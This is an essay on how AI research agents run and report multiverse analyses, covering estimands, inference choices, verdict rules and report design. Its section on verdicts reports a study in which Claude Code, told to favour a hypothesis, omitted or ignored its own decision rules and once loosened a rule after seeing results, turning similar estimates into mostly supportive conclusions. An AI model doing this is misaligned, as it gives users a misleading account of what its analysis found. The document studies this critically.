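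Neither group made a mistake. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, so it can rise while the number of shares falls, as long as the price rises fast enough. Someone who wants to know how much money passes through the market needs the dollar volume, while a broker who earns a fee on every share needs the share count.

Pooling the two groups gives a median rise of 5.84% a year and an interquartile range of 10.69 points. That range is almost exactly the distance between the two groups' medians (10.7 points). Among agents that used the same measure it was at most 0.25 points, so there was hardly any uncertainty about either trend. The pooled median was positive only because more agents had counted dollars. Most readers who saw only the pooled figures would conclude instead that volume probably rose, but that its trend is very uncertain. When Gao and Xiao repeated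 the task with 35 Codex agents, 34 of them counted shares, so a pilot run on Codex alone would probably have reported a fall, with a much narrower range.

The data on immigration and the welfare state have a similar problem. Miao and colleagues found that counting the immigrants already in a country (the stock) favoured negative conclusions, while counting new arrivals (the flow) favoured positive ones. A country can have a large settled immigrant population and few new arrivals, or the reverse. Of their 4,392 specifications, 71% gave a negative estimate, but that figure depends partly on how often the agents happened to pick each measure.

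Their agents also handled countries in different ways, which changed the question. Some specifications pooled all the countries, which largely compares places with more and less immigration. Others controlled for stable differences between countries, which compares each country with itself over time. Pooling multiplied the odds of a positive conclusion by 1.4, and controlling for the differences lowered them by a quarter.

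*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code and Codex each test the immigration hypothesis 20 times on the same survey. Claude Code's main specification usually put the stock and flow of immigrants into one model, which estimates the effect of new arrivals among countries with similar settled immigrant populations. Codex usually entered them separately, as did human researchers. In a sample of 20 human teams, none of the 342 models used both as main measures. Someone who replaced one of those teams with Claude Code might therefore have estimated an effect that none of the teams had set out to estimate.

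In the football project, the best-known case of analysts disagreeing, the teams may have disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argue in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that the organisers' question was unclear, so the teams interpreted it differently and chose different designs and models. Auspurg and Brüderl's reanalysis identified four interpretations, according to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 study in which several epidemiologists analysed one dataset. *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* (Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2025) describes these interpretations as ranging from a simple statistical association to complex causal questions about racial bias.

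These questions need different analyses. If players with dark skin more often play in positions that involve a lot of tackling, they will get more red cards even from fair referees. That difference belongs in an estimate of the association but not in an estimate of referees' bias.

Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with a clear question, a precisely defined quantity to estimate (an estimand) and causal reasoning based on theory, and report that the results then varied only within a narrow range. Morris, who blogs as tpmorris, fully agrees with their main point. In his view, it is dishonest to blame analytic choices for a spread that comes from different estimands, even when the analysts didn't notice the difference.

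A clear estimand doesn't always bring agreement, though. Bertran and colleagues fixed one for the same football data, and their AI agents still reached different conclusions. Auspurg and Brüderl also reasoned about what causes what, which probably explains some of the narrowness of their range. Someone with a different causal theory might get a narrow range around a different value.

The mixture of questions isn't necessarily a flaw in the project. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out that if the aim is to document how researchers tackle a dataset, their different interpretations are one of the findings. Someone who gives a research agent a loosely worded question should expect it to interpret the question in different ways too.

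### Rulings that every specification inherits

In Gao and Xiao's pipeline, an agent sets the designated inference before any alternative specification runs, so one decision can determine hundreds of results.

Paper H, one of the ten published studies reassessed, assigned treatment at random and had few clusters. The validating agent chose randomisation inference, which compares the real estimate with estimates from redrawn assignments. None of the 180 specifications was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.120.

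When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the pipeline, it chose a wild cluster bootstrap, the method used in the published paper. This method keeps the actual assignment and simulates new outcomes, typically by flipping the sign of the unexplained part of the outcome for whole clusters at random. The published conclusion then held in 38% of 120 specifications. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, also chose the bootstrap and rated the randomisation test questionable.

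Gao and Xiao note that the two methods test different things. Roughly, randomisation inference tests whether the estimate could be due to chance in who received the treatment, and the bootstrap tests whether it could be due to chance in the clusters' outcomes.

The conclusion's failure in all 180 specifications is closer to one judgement applied 180 times than to the 180 separate failures a reader will probably imagine. The two grids weren't identical, so that judgement may not explain the whole gap between 0% and 38%, but Gao and Xiao attribute the disagreement to it.

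Some of the evidence against Paper H doesn't depend on which test is right. The headline estimate was an interaction, meaning a difference in the treatment's effect between groups. The published model failed to remove a difference that existed before the treatment. When the agents redrew the treatment assignment many times with no effect built in, the model still gave an average estimate about four-fifths as large as the reported one. Removing the earlier difference brought that average to zero and cut the estimate under the real assignment by about 40%. A person deciding whether to believe Paper H would learn much more from this than from either survival rate.

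The models disagreed even more about Paper D, which had very few treated and untreated units. Small numbers limit what a randomisation test can show. If two units out of six are treated, for example, there are only 15 ways to choose them, so a standard randomisation test can't give a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.07. No specification could be significant at the 5% level however large the effect was, so we could learn nothing about the treatment from a survival rate of 0%.

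The first run avoided this problem by comparing the real estimate with estimates for 50 false start dates. By that standard, the claim about the first outcome held in 78% of specifications. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a test based on reassigning the units, judged it uninformative because there were so few units, and reported 0%. GPT-6 Astra concluded that none of the available methods gave an informative headline p-value, and that the false dates were useful only as a check on the design.

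The first two runs agreed on the direction of the effect (99% and 92% of estimates had the published sign) but not on whether the data could support any statement about significance. Gao and Xiao call their choice "one defensible ruling". If a report gave only the 78%, readers wouldn't know that two of the three models had ruled against giving any such figure.

### Turning estimates into a verdict

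Once the specifications have run, someone still has to turn the estimates into a conclusion. Suppose an analysis covers six outcomes and finds a significant negative effect on three of them. These same estimates support the hypothesis under a rule that requires an effect on only one outcome, but not under a rule that requires effects on four.

Alizadeh and colleagues studied whether a prompt could change this step. They had two agents, Claude Code running on Opus 4.7 and Codex running on GPT-5.5, test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. In each run the agent wrote a plan, fitted its models and wrote a conclusion. The researchers examined the methods and estimates separately from the verdict. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a confirmatory prompt, which told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results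 that best matched the hypothesis.

| Agent and prompt | Average share of estimates significantly below zero | Runs that concluded "support" | Plans with an explicit decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

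Claude Code's verdicts almost completely reversed, while its estimates changed little. Twenty runs per prompt are too few to rule out a modest shift in the estimates, but such a shift wouldn't explain 16 extra verdicts of support. Specification curves from the two sets of runs would look roughly the same.

The prompt changed the agents' methods, but these changes had little effect on the estimates. For example, Claude Code made less use of models that control for stable differences between countries and for changes common to all countries, while Codex made more.

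Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to rules that Claude Code left out, rather than rules it loosened. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 of its plans had no explicit rule for reaching a verdict, and at least 10 of those runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Under the neutral prompt, nine plans had no rule, and only two of those runs reached that conclusion. Claude Code actively loosened a rule in just three of the confirmatory runs. In one of them, it decided after seeing its results that it was enough for 16 of 18 estimates to point in the expected direction.

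Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, however, because only three more plans lacked a rule in the confirmatory runs than in the neutral runs. At least six of the eight confirmatory runs with a rule must also have concluded support, whereas none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule did. The bigger change was that the agent used its rule less often at the end. Conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 in the neutral runs to two in the confirmatory runs. Writing a rule down in advance therefore gives limited protection if the agent can ignore it later. It would be safer for a script to apply the rule to the estimates.

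Codex barely changed its verdicts, and the experiment covered only one research question, so we shouldn't assume that all agents are this easy to steer. But Codex used more lenient rules under the confirmatory prompt. Five runs, up from one, counted a significant negative result for either the stock or the flow as support. If immigration had no effect, each result would have a 2.5% chance of being significantly negative, and two independent results would have a 4.9% chance of including at least one that was.

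Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agents they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. It had little effect on the estimates or the verdicts. Miao and colleagues found that beliefs produced a large gap, but they looked at the single result that each agent picked out of a hundred. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which would largely hide biased selection.

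People's conclusions don't always follow their estimates closely either. Among the 73 human teams that originally tested this hypothesis, the share of each team's results that supported it explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

A survival rate also includes a verdict rule, because it counts each result as a success or failure at a fixed threshold. In Paper G, the published specification had a p-value of 0.033. The agents found a problem in how the sample was built, and several defensible corrections gave p-values from 0.051 to 0.098. The survival rate counts all of these as failures, although 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than 0.049.

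### Weak analyses and wide ranges

Sorting the forks beforehand should keep bad analyses out, but the ones that pass can still vary widely in quality. tpmorris would ideally give more weight to analyses with weaker or more plausible assumptions, but he doubts that anyone could settle the weights and thinks trying would start a never-ending argument. Most multiverse analyses avoid that argument by counting every specification equally.

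Counting every specification equally can make a fairly stable result look disputed. In Paper C, eight of 176 specifications reversed the direction of the effect. All eight used unmatched samples, in which the agents hadn't selected comparison cases to resemble the treated ones. A reader told only that about 5% of the estimates pointed the other way wouldn't know that they all came from arguably the weakest comparison in the set.

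Some of the spread in the football project may also have come from analyses that the other teams already had doubts about. Silberzahn and colleagues found that peers' ratings of quality explained little of the variation in results. But *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* cites later work on the same project which found that the analyses peers had more confidence in gave more similar results.

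A wide range of results also makes it easy for readers to keep whatever view they started with. Rohrer and colleagues discuss two ways to read such a range. The first, which many people use, is to treat the most common result as the most likely to be true, but the share of specifications that produce a result isn't the probability that it's true. The second is to treat any result that appears at least once as possible, which makes sense only if every specification is justified. On that reading, the immigration data are compatible with an effect in either direction, so readers who expect immigration to erode support for welfare and readers who expect the opposite can both find estimates that support their view.

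More analysis doesn't always resolve such disagreements. Borjas and Breznau reported that the human teams' views on immigration had influenced their findings. Auspurg and Brüderl responded that the evidence was fragile and that the significant results disappeared once they corrected a coding error. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject this criticism and maintain that their conclusions need no correction. Studies of AI agents use the gap between human teams as a benchmark, so that benchmark is also in dispute.

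### What people want a multiverse for

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue that the value of a multiverse analysis depends on its purpose. It can help researchers reflect on or criticise a study, persuade readers that a result is solid, or draw conclusions from data. It can fail at each for different reasons.

A multiverse analysis used as criticism shows that a published result could easily have come out differently. Steegen, Gelman and colleagues used it this way on the study of fertility and religiosity. Mixing estimands does little harm here, provided the original researchers might plausibly have switched between them. Problems arise if readers expect the analysis to reveal the right answer. Researchers could study fertility better by following women until their next period to date ovulation more precisely, but reanalysing the existing data can't supply those measurements.

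Rohrer and her colleagues used a specification curve to persuade readers that birth order makes almost no difference to narrow personality traits, such as risk-taking. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications found no significant difference, so readers could accept the conclusion whichever specification they preferred. This approach fails when readers disagree about which analyses belong in the set, as the two teams that studied teenagers and technology did. Researchers could also quietly leave out a multiverse analysis that undermined their main result.

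Drawing conclusions is the most demanding use of the spread, and the one most people want from a research agent. Mixed estimands are a serious problem here, because there is no reason to expect different questions to have the same answer. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that running many analyses appeals to researchers partly because it seems to spare them from committing to assumptions. To justify a set of control variables, for example, a researcher has to take a position on what causes what. Running every combination of controls in the literature avoids that. The number of results also looks rigorous and makes the work harder to criticise, since each of several hundred specifications may have a different fault.

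In her blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman warns against treating multiverse analysis as "a data-driven way to defer hard decisions". She sees no reason to expect people to agree on a set of analyses more easily than on a single one. She also thinks the problem will become more pressing now that an agent can generate a multiverse analysis from a published paper with very little effort.

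None of the three wants to abandon the method. They compare it to the textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion, which leaves out measurement error, nonresponse and much else. The formula is still a useful baseline as long as nobody takes it too seriously.

Their warning applies much less to an agent that reports results separately with and without a disputed control, such as fatigue in the inflammation example, than to one that pools them, because separate results show that whether to include the control is still an open question.

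### What the replies answer

One reply to these objections is that a single analysis depends on the same judgements and usually makes them harder to see. If a human tells the agent to count dollars, the report will give a rise of 6.1% a year, and readers will have no reason to wonder about shares. A single analysis of Paper H would still need an inference method, and any conclusion needs a rule for reaching it. Pooled questions, contested inference and loose verdict rules are therefore poor reasons to go back to reporting one specification.

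This reply does less to answer the worry about weak analyses, because a single carefully chosen specification has no weak ones mixed in. It also doesn't deal with the false impression of completeness. Readers may well realise that a single analysis could have been done differently, but may assume that a thousand analyses leave nothing to try. And although readers can't see the judgement behind a single analysis, the person who made it knows about it and can be asked to defend it, whereas there may be no such person when an agent pools everything.

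A better reply is that the agent can report the results separately for each option. For trading volume, this replaces one very wide range with two precise answers. For Paper H, it shows 0% and 38% side by side, each with its method. Readers who distrust unmatched samples can disregard the results based on them. Separate results meet the objections about pooled questions, contested inference and weak analyses, as long as the agent's list includes the option that matters. The agent can also show whether the conclusion depends on the verdict rule by giving the conclusion under each plausible rule.

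Separate results help more when a few choices account for most of the spread. In the pilot, splitting the volume estimates by measure removed nearly all of the spread. But splitting the market-efficiency estimates by their most influential choice left interquartile ranges of 1.45 to 2.73 points, compared with 2.43 for all the agents together.

The results from human teams studying immigration were even harder to explain. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to catalogue every decision that the 73 teams made. The decisions they catalogued explained less than 2.6% of the variance in the teams' numerical results. With data like these, an agent could break the results down by every option on its list and still not learn why the estimates differ.

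Neither reply answers Hullman's objection about hard decisions. An agent can correctly report that dollar volume rose and share volume fell, but someone who has to act on the answer still needs to decide which quantity matters. A broker paid per share would be wrong to plan for higher income because the median estimate was positive.

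## Writing the report and putting the remaining questions to a human

A broker who earns a fee on every share needs to know that dollar volume and share volume moved in opposite directions before choosing between them. The broker could find this in a plot of 150 estimates with some study, but an agent can state it in a few sentences next to the question the broker has to answer.

### What the report contains

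A usable report has seven parts, in this order:

1. The estimand: which effect, on which outcome, for whom.
2. The forks the agent fixed, with a reason for each. These include the designated inference and the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.
3. The forks the agent ran, the number of specifications, and how many of them failed to run.
4. The conclusion that holds under every option, if there is one.
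5. Each decisive fork, with the result under each option.
6. What the agent left out, including options it rejected, forks it held at a default, and flaws that every specification might share.
7. One or two questions that only the human can answer.

The report states the estimand first because the numbers can't be understood without it. It lists the fixed choices before the results because a reader who rejects one of them, such as the clustering level, has reason to distrust every estimate. It ends with only a few questions, because a long list would leave the human to work out which ones matter and use up the attention the agent was trying to save.

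For the tutoring example, with its 12 estimates, the report might read:

> The agent ran 12 analyses to estimate by how many points the tutoring programme changes maths scores at this school, combining two tests, three outlier rules and two sets of control variables. Before seeing any estimates, it fixed the method for standard errors and the 5% significance threshold. Only the choice of test changed the conclusion. On the programme's own test, the estimated gain is 3.9 to 4.6 points, and all six results are significant. On the national exam, the estimates run from −0.3 to 0.4 points and none is significant, though a gain or loss of about 2 points remains possible. The analyses don't cover later years, and all 12 would overstate the benefit if stronger pupils were more likely to get tutoring. Does the school want to know whether pupils learned what the programme teaches, or whether it raises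 their national exam scores?

The report omits the pooled median of 2.15 points, which describes neither test. Its question is about the school's purpose, so a head teacher can answer it without knowing any statistics. A complete table of forks and options can go in an appendix, as *IPMAN* recommends for any multiverse analysis.

The example still has a flaw. When the school reads the question, it already knows which answer makes the programme look like a success and which makes it look like a waste of money.

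### Asking before or after the results

Someone who has paid for the tutoring may sincerely decide that they meant the programme's own test all along. Researchers face the same temptation. Liu (2022), in *Supporting Reliable Data Analysis by Evaluating All Reasonable Analytic Decisions*, interviewed researchers about their decisions and confirmed that they may try several options in search of a desirable result, though they also had other reasons for exploring alternatives. One researcher, who studied how web design affects reading, had revised several decisions in response to her results or to reviewers' comments. For example, she merged two experimental conditions because their effects were similar.

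The school can see both answers and only has to pick one, so the risk that its preferences will influence the choice is probably greater than for researchers who must build an analysis before they can see its result. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, the beliefs and attitudes of 73 such teams explained little of the variation in their results, although Borjas and Breznau later reported that the teams' views on immigration did matter. The school's risk also grows with each question, because someone who answers three two-option questions with all the results in view is choosing among eight results.

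Asking before the agent runs anything avoids this, but then the human can't tell which questions matter. There are at least three ways to reduce the problem:

| Remedy | What the human sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the estimand first | The possible questions, but no results | The human may not know yet, or the agent may not notice that there are two questions |
| Say which forks are decisive, but not in which direction | The choices that change the conclusion | The human may guess the direction |
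| Have the human rule on validity blind | The options and the case for each, but no results | It takes expertise, and much of the effort may go on forks that change nothing |

By default, the agent should ask about the estimand first, because it can often tell without any estimates that two options answer different questions. The school could have said in a minute which test it cared about. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that people may not know their own preferences, and that asking about those preferences can change them. Some ambiguities, perhaps including the choice between signed and absolute autocorrelation, also emerge only during the work.

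For these later forks, the agent can run every analysis and then tell the human that the conclusion depends on a particular choice, but not which option favours which result. This works poorly for the tutoring programme, since anyone would guess that the programme does better on its own test. It should work better for immigration and welfare, where few people could guess how counting settled immigrants rather than new arrivals affects the result.

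Because the agent has seen the results, it could also reveal which way an option moves them by describing that option more favorably, listing it first or recommending it. To prevent this, an agent that has seen no results could write the descriptions, and a script could put them in random order.

In a blind ruling on validity, the human says whether each option would be an acceptable way to answer the question, without seeing the results. They can accept several options, so they don't have to invent a preference. For example, a football expert who knows that players change clubs could rule on whether to control for a player's current club without seeing any odds ratios. But a full list can run to hundreds of options, and no one would review that many carefully, so it makes sense to reserve blind rulings for decisive forks.

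An agent can combine all three remedies. It first asks the human about the estimand and runs the specifications. It then asks the human to settle the remaining decisive forks, without revealing which way each option moves the result, and logs the answers before showing the results. The report should still give the result under every defensible option, and the human's answers only determine which one is treated as the main result. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* presents a tool researchers can use to write down the forks and options.

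People sometimes have good reasons to change their answers after seeing the results. For instance, an absurd estimate may reveal that someone coded a variable backwards. The log should keep the first answer and the reason for the change.

### How ForkSCOPE finds forks and hides their direction

ForkSCOPE, a tool that Balaji and colleagues released in September 2026, already does some of this. It takes a collection of finished analyses of one dataset and works out from their code which choices the analysts made, without starting from a list of expected forks. Most of the work falls to language models that follow fixed prompts:

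1. The model divides each script into lines that carry out an analytic choice and lines that don't, such as those that load files. Every line has to go somewhere, and the software rejects any answer that skips one. The model divides the write-up into claims in a similar way.
2. It matches each choice in the code to any claim that describes it. A choice with no matching claim is a silent decision.
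3. It groups choices that do the same thing under different names into a single option. When in doubt it keeps them apart, because a wrong merger would make the analysts seem to agree when they didn't.
4. It groups the options into forks by asking whether one competent analyst could do both things in one script. If not, the options are rivals at the same fork. Options that appear together in two or more analyses are probably not rivals, so the software separates them.

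Some questions remain open after these steps, such as whether two forks are the same. The software ranks these questions in a file for the person in charge, with the evidence for each and what would change under each answer. That person can reply when it suits them. Scripts then apply the answers one at a time, log what each one changed and rerun the checks.

Balaji and colleagues used 223 football analyses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents produced 204 of them in Bertran and colleagues' experiment, and human teams produced the other 19 in the original project. ForkSCOPE extracted 3,946 individual choices and grouped them into 777 options at 317 forks.

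Only 17 of the forks were what Balaji and colleagues call pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and the analyses were divided over them. To measure the division, they calculate an effective number of options,

*N* = 1 / Σₒ *s*ₒ²

where *s*ₒ is the share of analyses that took option *o*. An even split between two options gives *N* = 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. A pivotal fork needs more than 1.5. Never reaching the fork also counts as an option, so a fork that half of the analyses reached and all settled in the same way would score 2 as well.

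Analysts can disagree about a choice that doesn't change the conclusion, so a pivotal fork isn't necessarily decisive. Balaji and colleagues used these forks to predict the results of held-out analyses. The 17 forks accounted for about 26% of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, but only 3% of the variation in the logarithm of the odds ratio. In a wider set of 36 forks, the method for standard errors contributed most to the verdict, though all of these figures are only associations.

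The write-ups were a poor guide to what the code did. The tool could use the text alone to recover about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. The write-ups left out only 7% to 9% of decisions entirely, so many of the decisions the tool couldn't recover were presumably mentioned too vaguely to reconstruct. The 7% to 9% figure is uncertain, because the rate of unmentioned decisions roughly doubled in one comparison when a different Claude model did the reading, and nobody has established which model was more accurate.

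A standard checklist would also have missed many of these choices. Of the most common ones, 60% were not in the list of decisions that Bertran and colleagues had drawn up for the same analyses. For example, some agents had searched for specifications outside the script they delivered, or turned off all warning messages. An agent that has just finished a multiverse analysis could compare its own code with its draft report in the same way, then add any decisions missing from the report to the list of forks it held fixed.

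People explore the finished map in an interactive viewer, which shows how much each fork contributes to the variation in results but not which option pushes a result up or down. Balaji and colleagues left out the direction so that reviewers would concentrate on whether the tool had identified the forks and options correctly. A determined user could probably still work it out by browsing individual analyses in the viewer. Users can also pick the option they find most defensible at each contested fork. The tool checks that these choices are compatible, then compares them with similar analyses from the collection.

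The main forks seem to be reliable. When Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the map from scratch, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same. The total number of forks is much less certain, since repeating the grouping step ten times on fixed sets of options gave between roughly 281 and 317. Three of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that a few forks combined two choices, such as which variables to include and how to transform them. The whole exercise cost $804 in model use, or about $3.60 per analysis.

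Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested ForkSCOPE with its intended users, so we don't know whether hiding the direction leads to better decisions.

### How people read several results

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on how people's beliefs change when they see several analyses instead of one. The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. For one question they saw a single analysis, deliberately the most extreme available. For the other they saw a specification curve with three or nine analyses. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the results.

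The main measure was how much weight people gave to an extreme result:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees an estimate of 10 and ends at 6 has given that estimate a weight of 0.6. Showing several analyses lowered the average weight by 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41) and brought people's final beliefs closer to the median of all the analyses. People also spent about 138 seconds longer on the display with several analyses and found the task harder, but two-thirds still preferred it to the single analysis.

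But seeing the disagreement didn't clearly make people less certain. The range of values they considered plausible widened by only about 2% of the scale, and the interval for that change included zero. Some readers may therefore have changed their belief but remained overconfident.

Their explanations support this. Seven participants said they had widened their uncertainty, but five had settled on the median and four had looked for the one correct analysis. One of those four also chose the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, which is the risk of asking a question after showing the results. Settling on the median is sensible when the options are equivalent, but it would mislead a reader of the tutoring results.

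The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of showing several analyses, because an agent that reports one result won't always report the most extreme one. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three, but each of those groups had only 24 people, so the experiment is weak evidence about how many to show. It does not, however, give any reason to think that a busy reader needs the full curve.

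Outside data analysis, MIT CSAIL reports that showing fifteen people alternative framings changed how they explored options in philosophy, AI alignment and poetry.

The choice of plot may also affect what readers conclude. Sarma, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Milliways* that histograms and specification curves draw attention to how often each result appears, which can lead readers to mistake the most common result for the most likely one.

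Sarma and colleagues built an interactive display that shows the uncertainty of each analysis separately. It also includes the raw data and the code, and lets readers remove options they consider unreasonable. Five researchers tried it and could do the usual tasks, but all five already knew about multiverse analysis. Jessica Hullman, who worked on the display, has asked how such analyses can help readers who may struggle with the uncertainty in even one result.

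*IPMAN* proposes a simpler picture, a tree. An algorithm repeatedly splits the estimates at whichever fork best separates high from low, then removes the splits that matter least. In the paper's examples, the remaining tree has to account for at least 90% of the variance. The choice of test alone accounts for more than that in the tutoring example, so the tree would have one split, with the programme's test on one branch and the national exam on the other. The 150-word report gives nearly the same information in words. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, though, and the algorithm could remove a decisive fork that explains little of the variance. *IPMAN* does not report testing the trees with readers.

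### Reports by independent analysts

Even a well-written report covers only the alternatives that its author thought of. To address this, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Introducing synchronous robustness reports* that journals publish two or three short reanalyses by other people alongside an important paper. In their example, nine expert teams estimated how fast COVID-19 was spreading in Britain in October 2020. One team's results allowed for a shrinking epidemic, while another's suggested that every 100 infected people would infect 166 more. A government that relied on either team alone would have had a misleadingly narrow range.

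The procedure begins when a journal accepts a paper. An editor invites independent experts to reanalyse the data, ideally with help from a methods editor who chooses teams with different approaches. Each report has at most 500 words and one figure or table. It gives the goal, methods, results and conclusion, including how far the reanalysis supports the original, and links to the code. Bartoš and colleagues think a team could finish in three weeks and the whole process, including review, should take no more than six.

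No journal had tried this when they proposed it, so they founded one to show that it could work. *Introducing the Journal of Robustness Reports*, by Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, describes much the same format, but for reports on papers already in print. Report authors must also say whether they could reproduce the original result. The journal publishes reports by invitation only, and only when it has at least two independent reports on the same paper. The original authors may get a chance to reply, and an editor may add a summary.

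The first two reports examined a taste test in which people seemed to prefer a Belgian mineral water to Amsterdam tap water. Bartoš and colleagues meant the reports only to illustrate the format, but found that both gave a different view of the data, even though the experiment was simple.

Independent reanalysis has several advantages that an agent can't get by checking its own work. The reanalysts didn't write the original list of options, so they may use a method that isn't on it. They have no result of their own to defend, unlike most researchers, who analyse data they collected themselves. The journal also accepts or rejects a report regardless of whether it agrees with the original, and the rule about two reports makes it harder to publish a single convenient one.

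Two reports are still a small sample. Of the 29 football teams, 20 found a significant effect and nine didn't. If we drew three of those teams at random, one as the original authors and two as the reanalysts, all three would agree about significance 33% of the time, and the reports would miss the disagreement. A multiverse analysis covers far more combinations but usually starts from one list, so the two methods work well together. *TOP 2025*, an update to a set of guidelines on research transparency, lists both multiverse studies and studies with many analysts among the ways to verify a result.

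Most work by research agents will never get an independent report from a human. For routine questions, an agent from another company can write the independent report using only the data and the question, although it may share some of the first agent's habits. When an important decision depends on the answer, it is worth paying a person to write the report.

### Checks for a finished report

A person judging a report can catch many of these problems without rerunning anything:

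| Check | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Find the sentence that gives the effect, the outcome and the population | The spread mixes answers to different questions |
| For each decisive fork, look for a separate result under each option | A pooled median or percentage hides the disagreement |
| Name a choice that experts in the field argue about, and look for it among the forks run, fixed or rejected | The agent never thought of an important option |
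| Compare the report with the dated plan, including the inference method and the verdict rule | The agent changed its method or its standard after seeing results |
| Check that the specifications reported and the recorded failures add up to the number planned | Inconvenient or broken analyses have disappeared |
| Pick a few lines of code that drop or recode data, and find them in the report | The agent made silent decisions |
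| Look for a test that every specification could have failed | All the analyses share a flaw |
| Check in the log what the human had seen before answering each question | The human may have chosen the answer they preferred |
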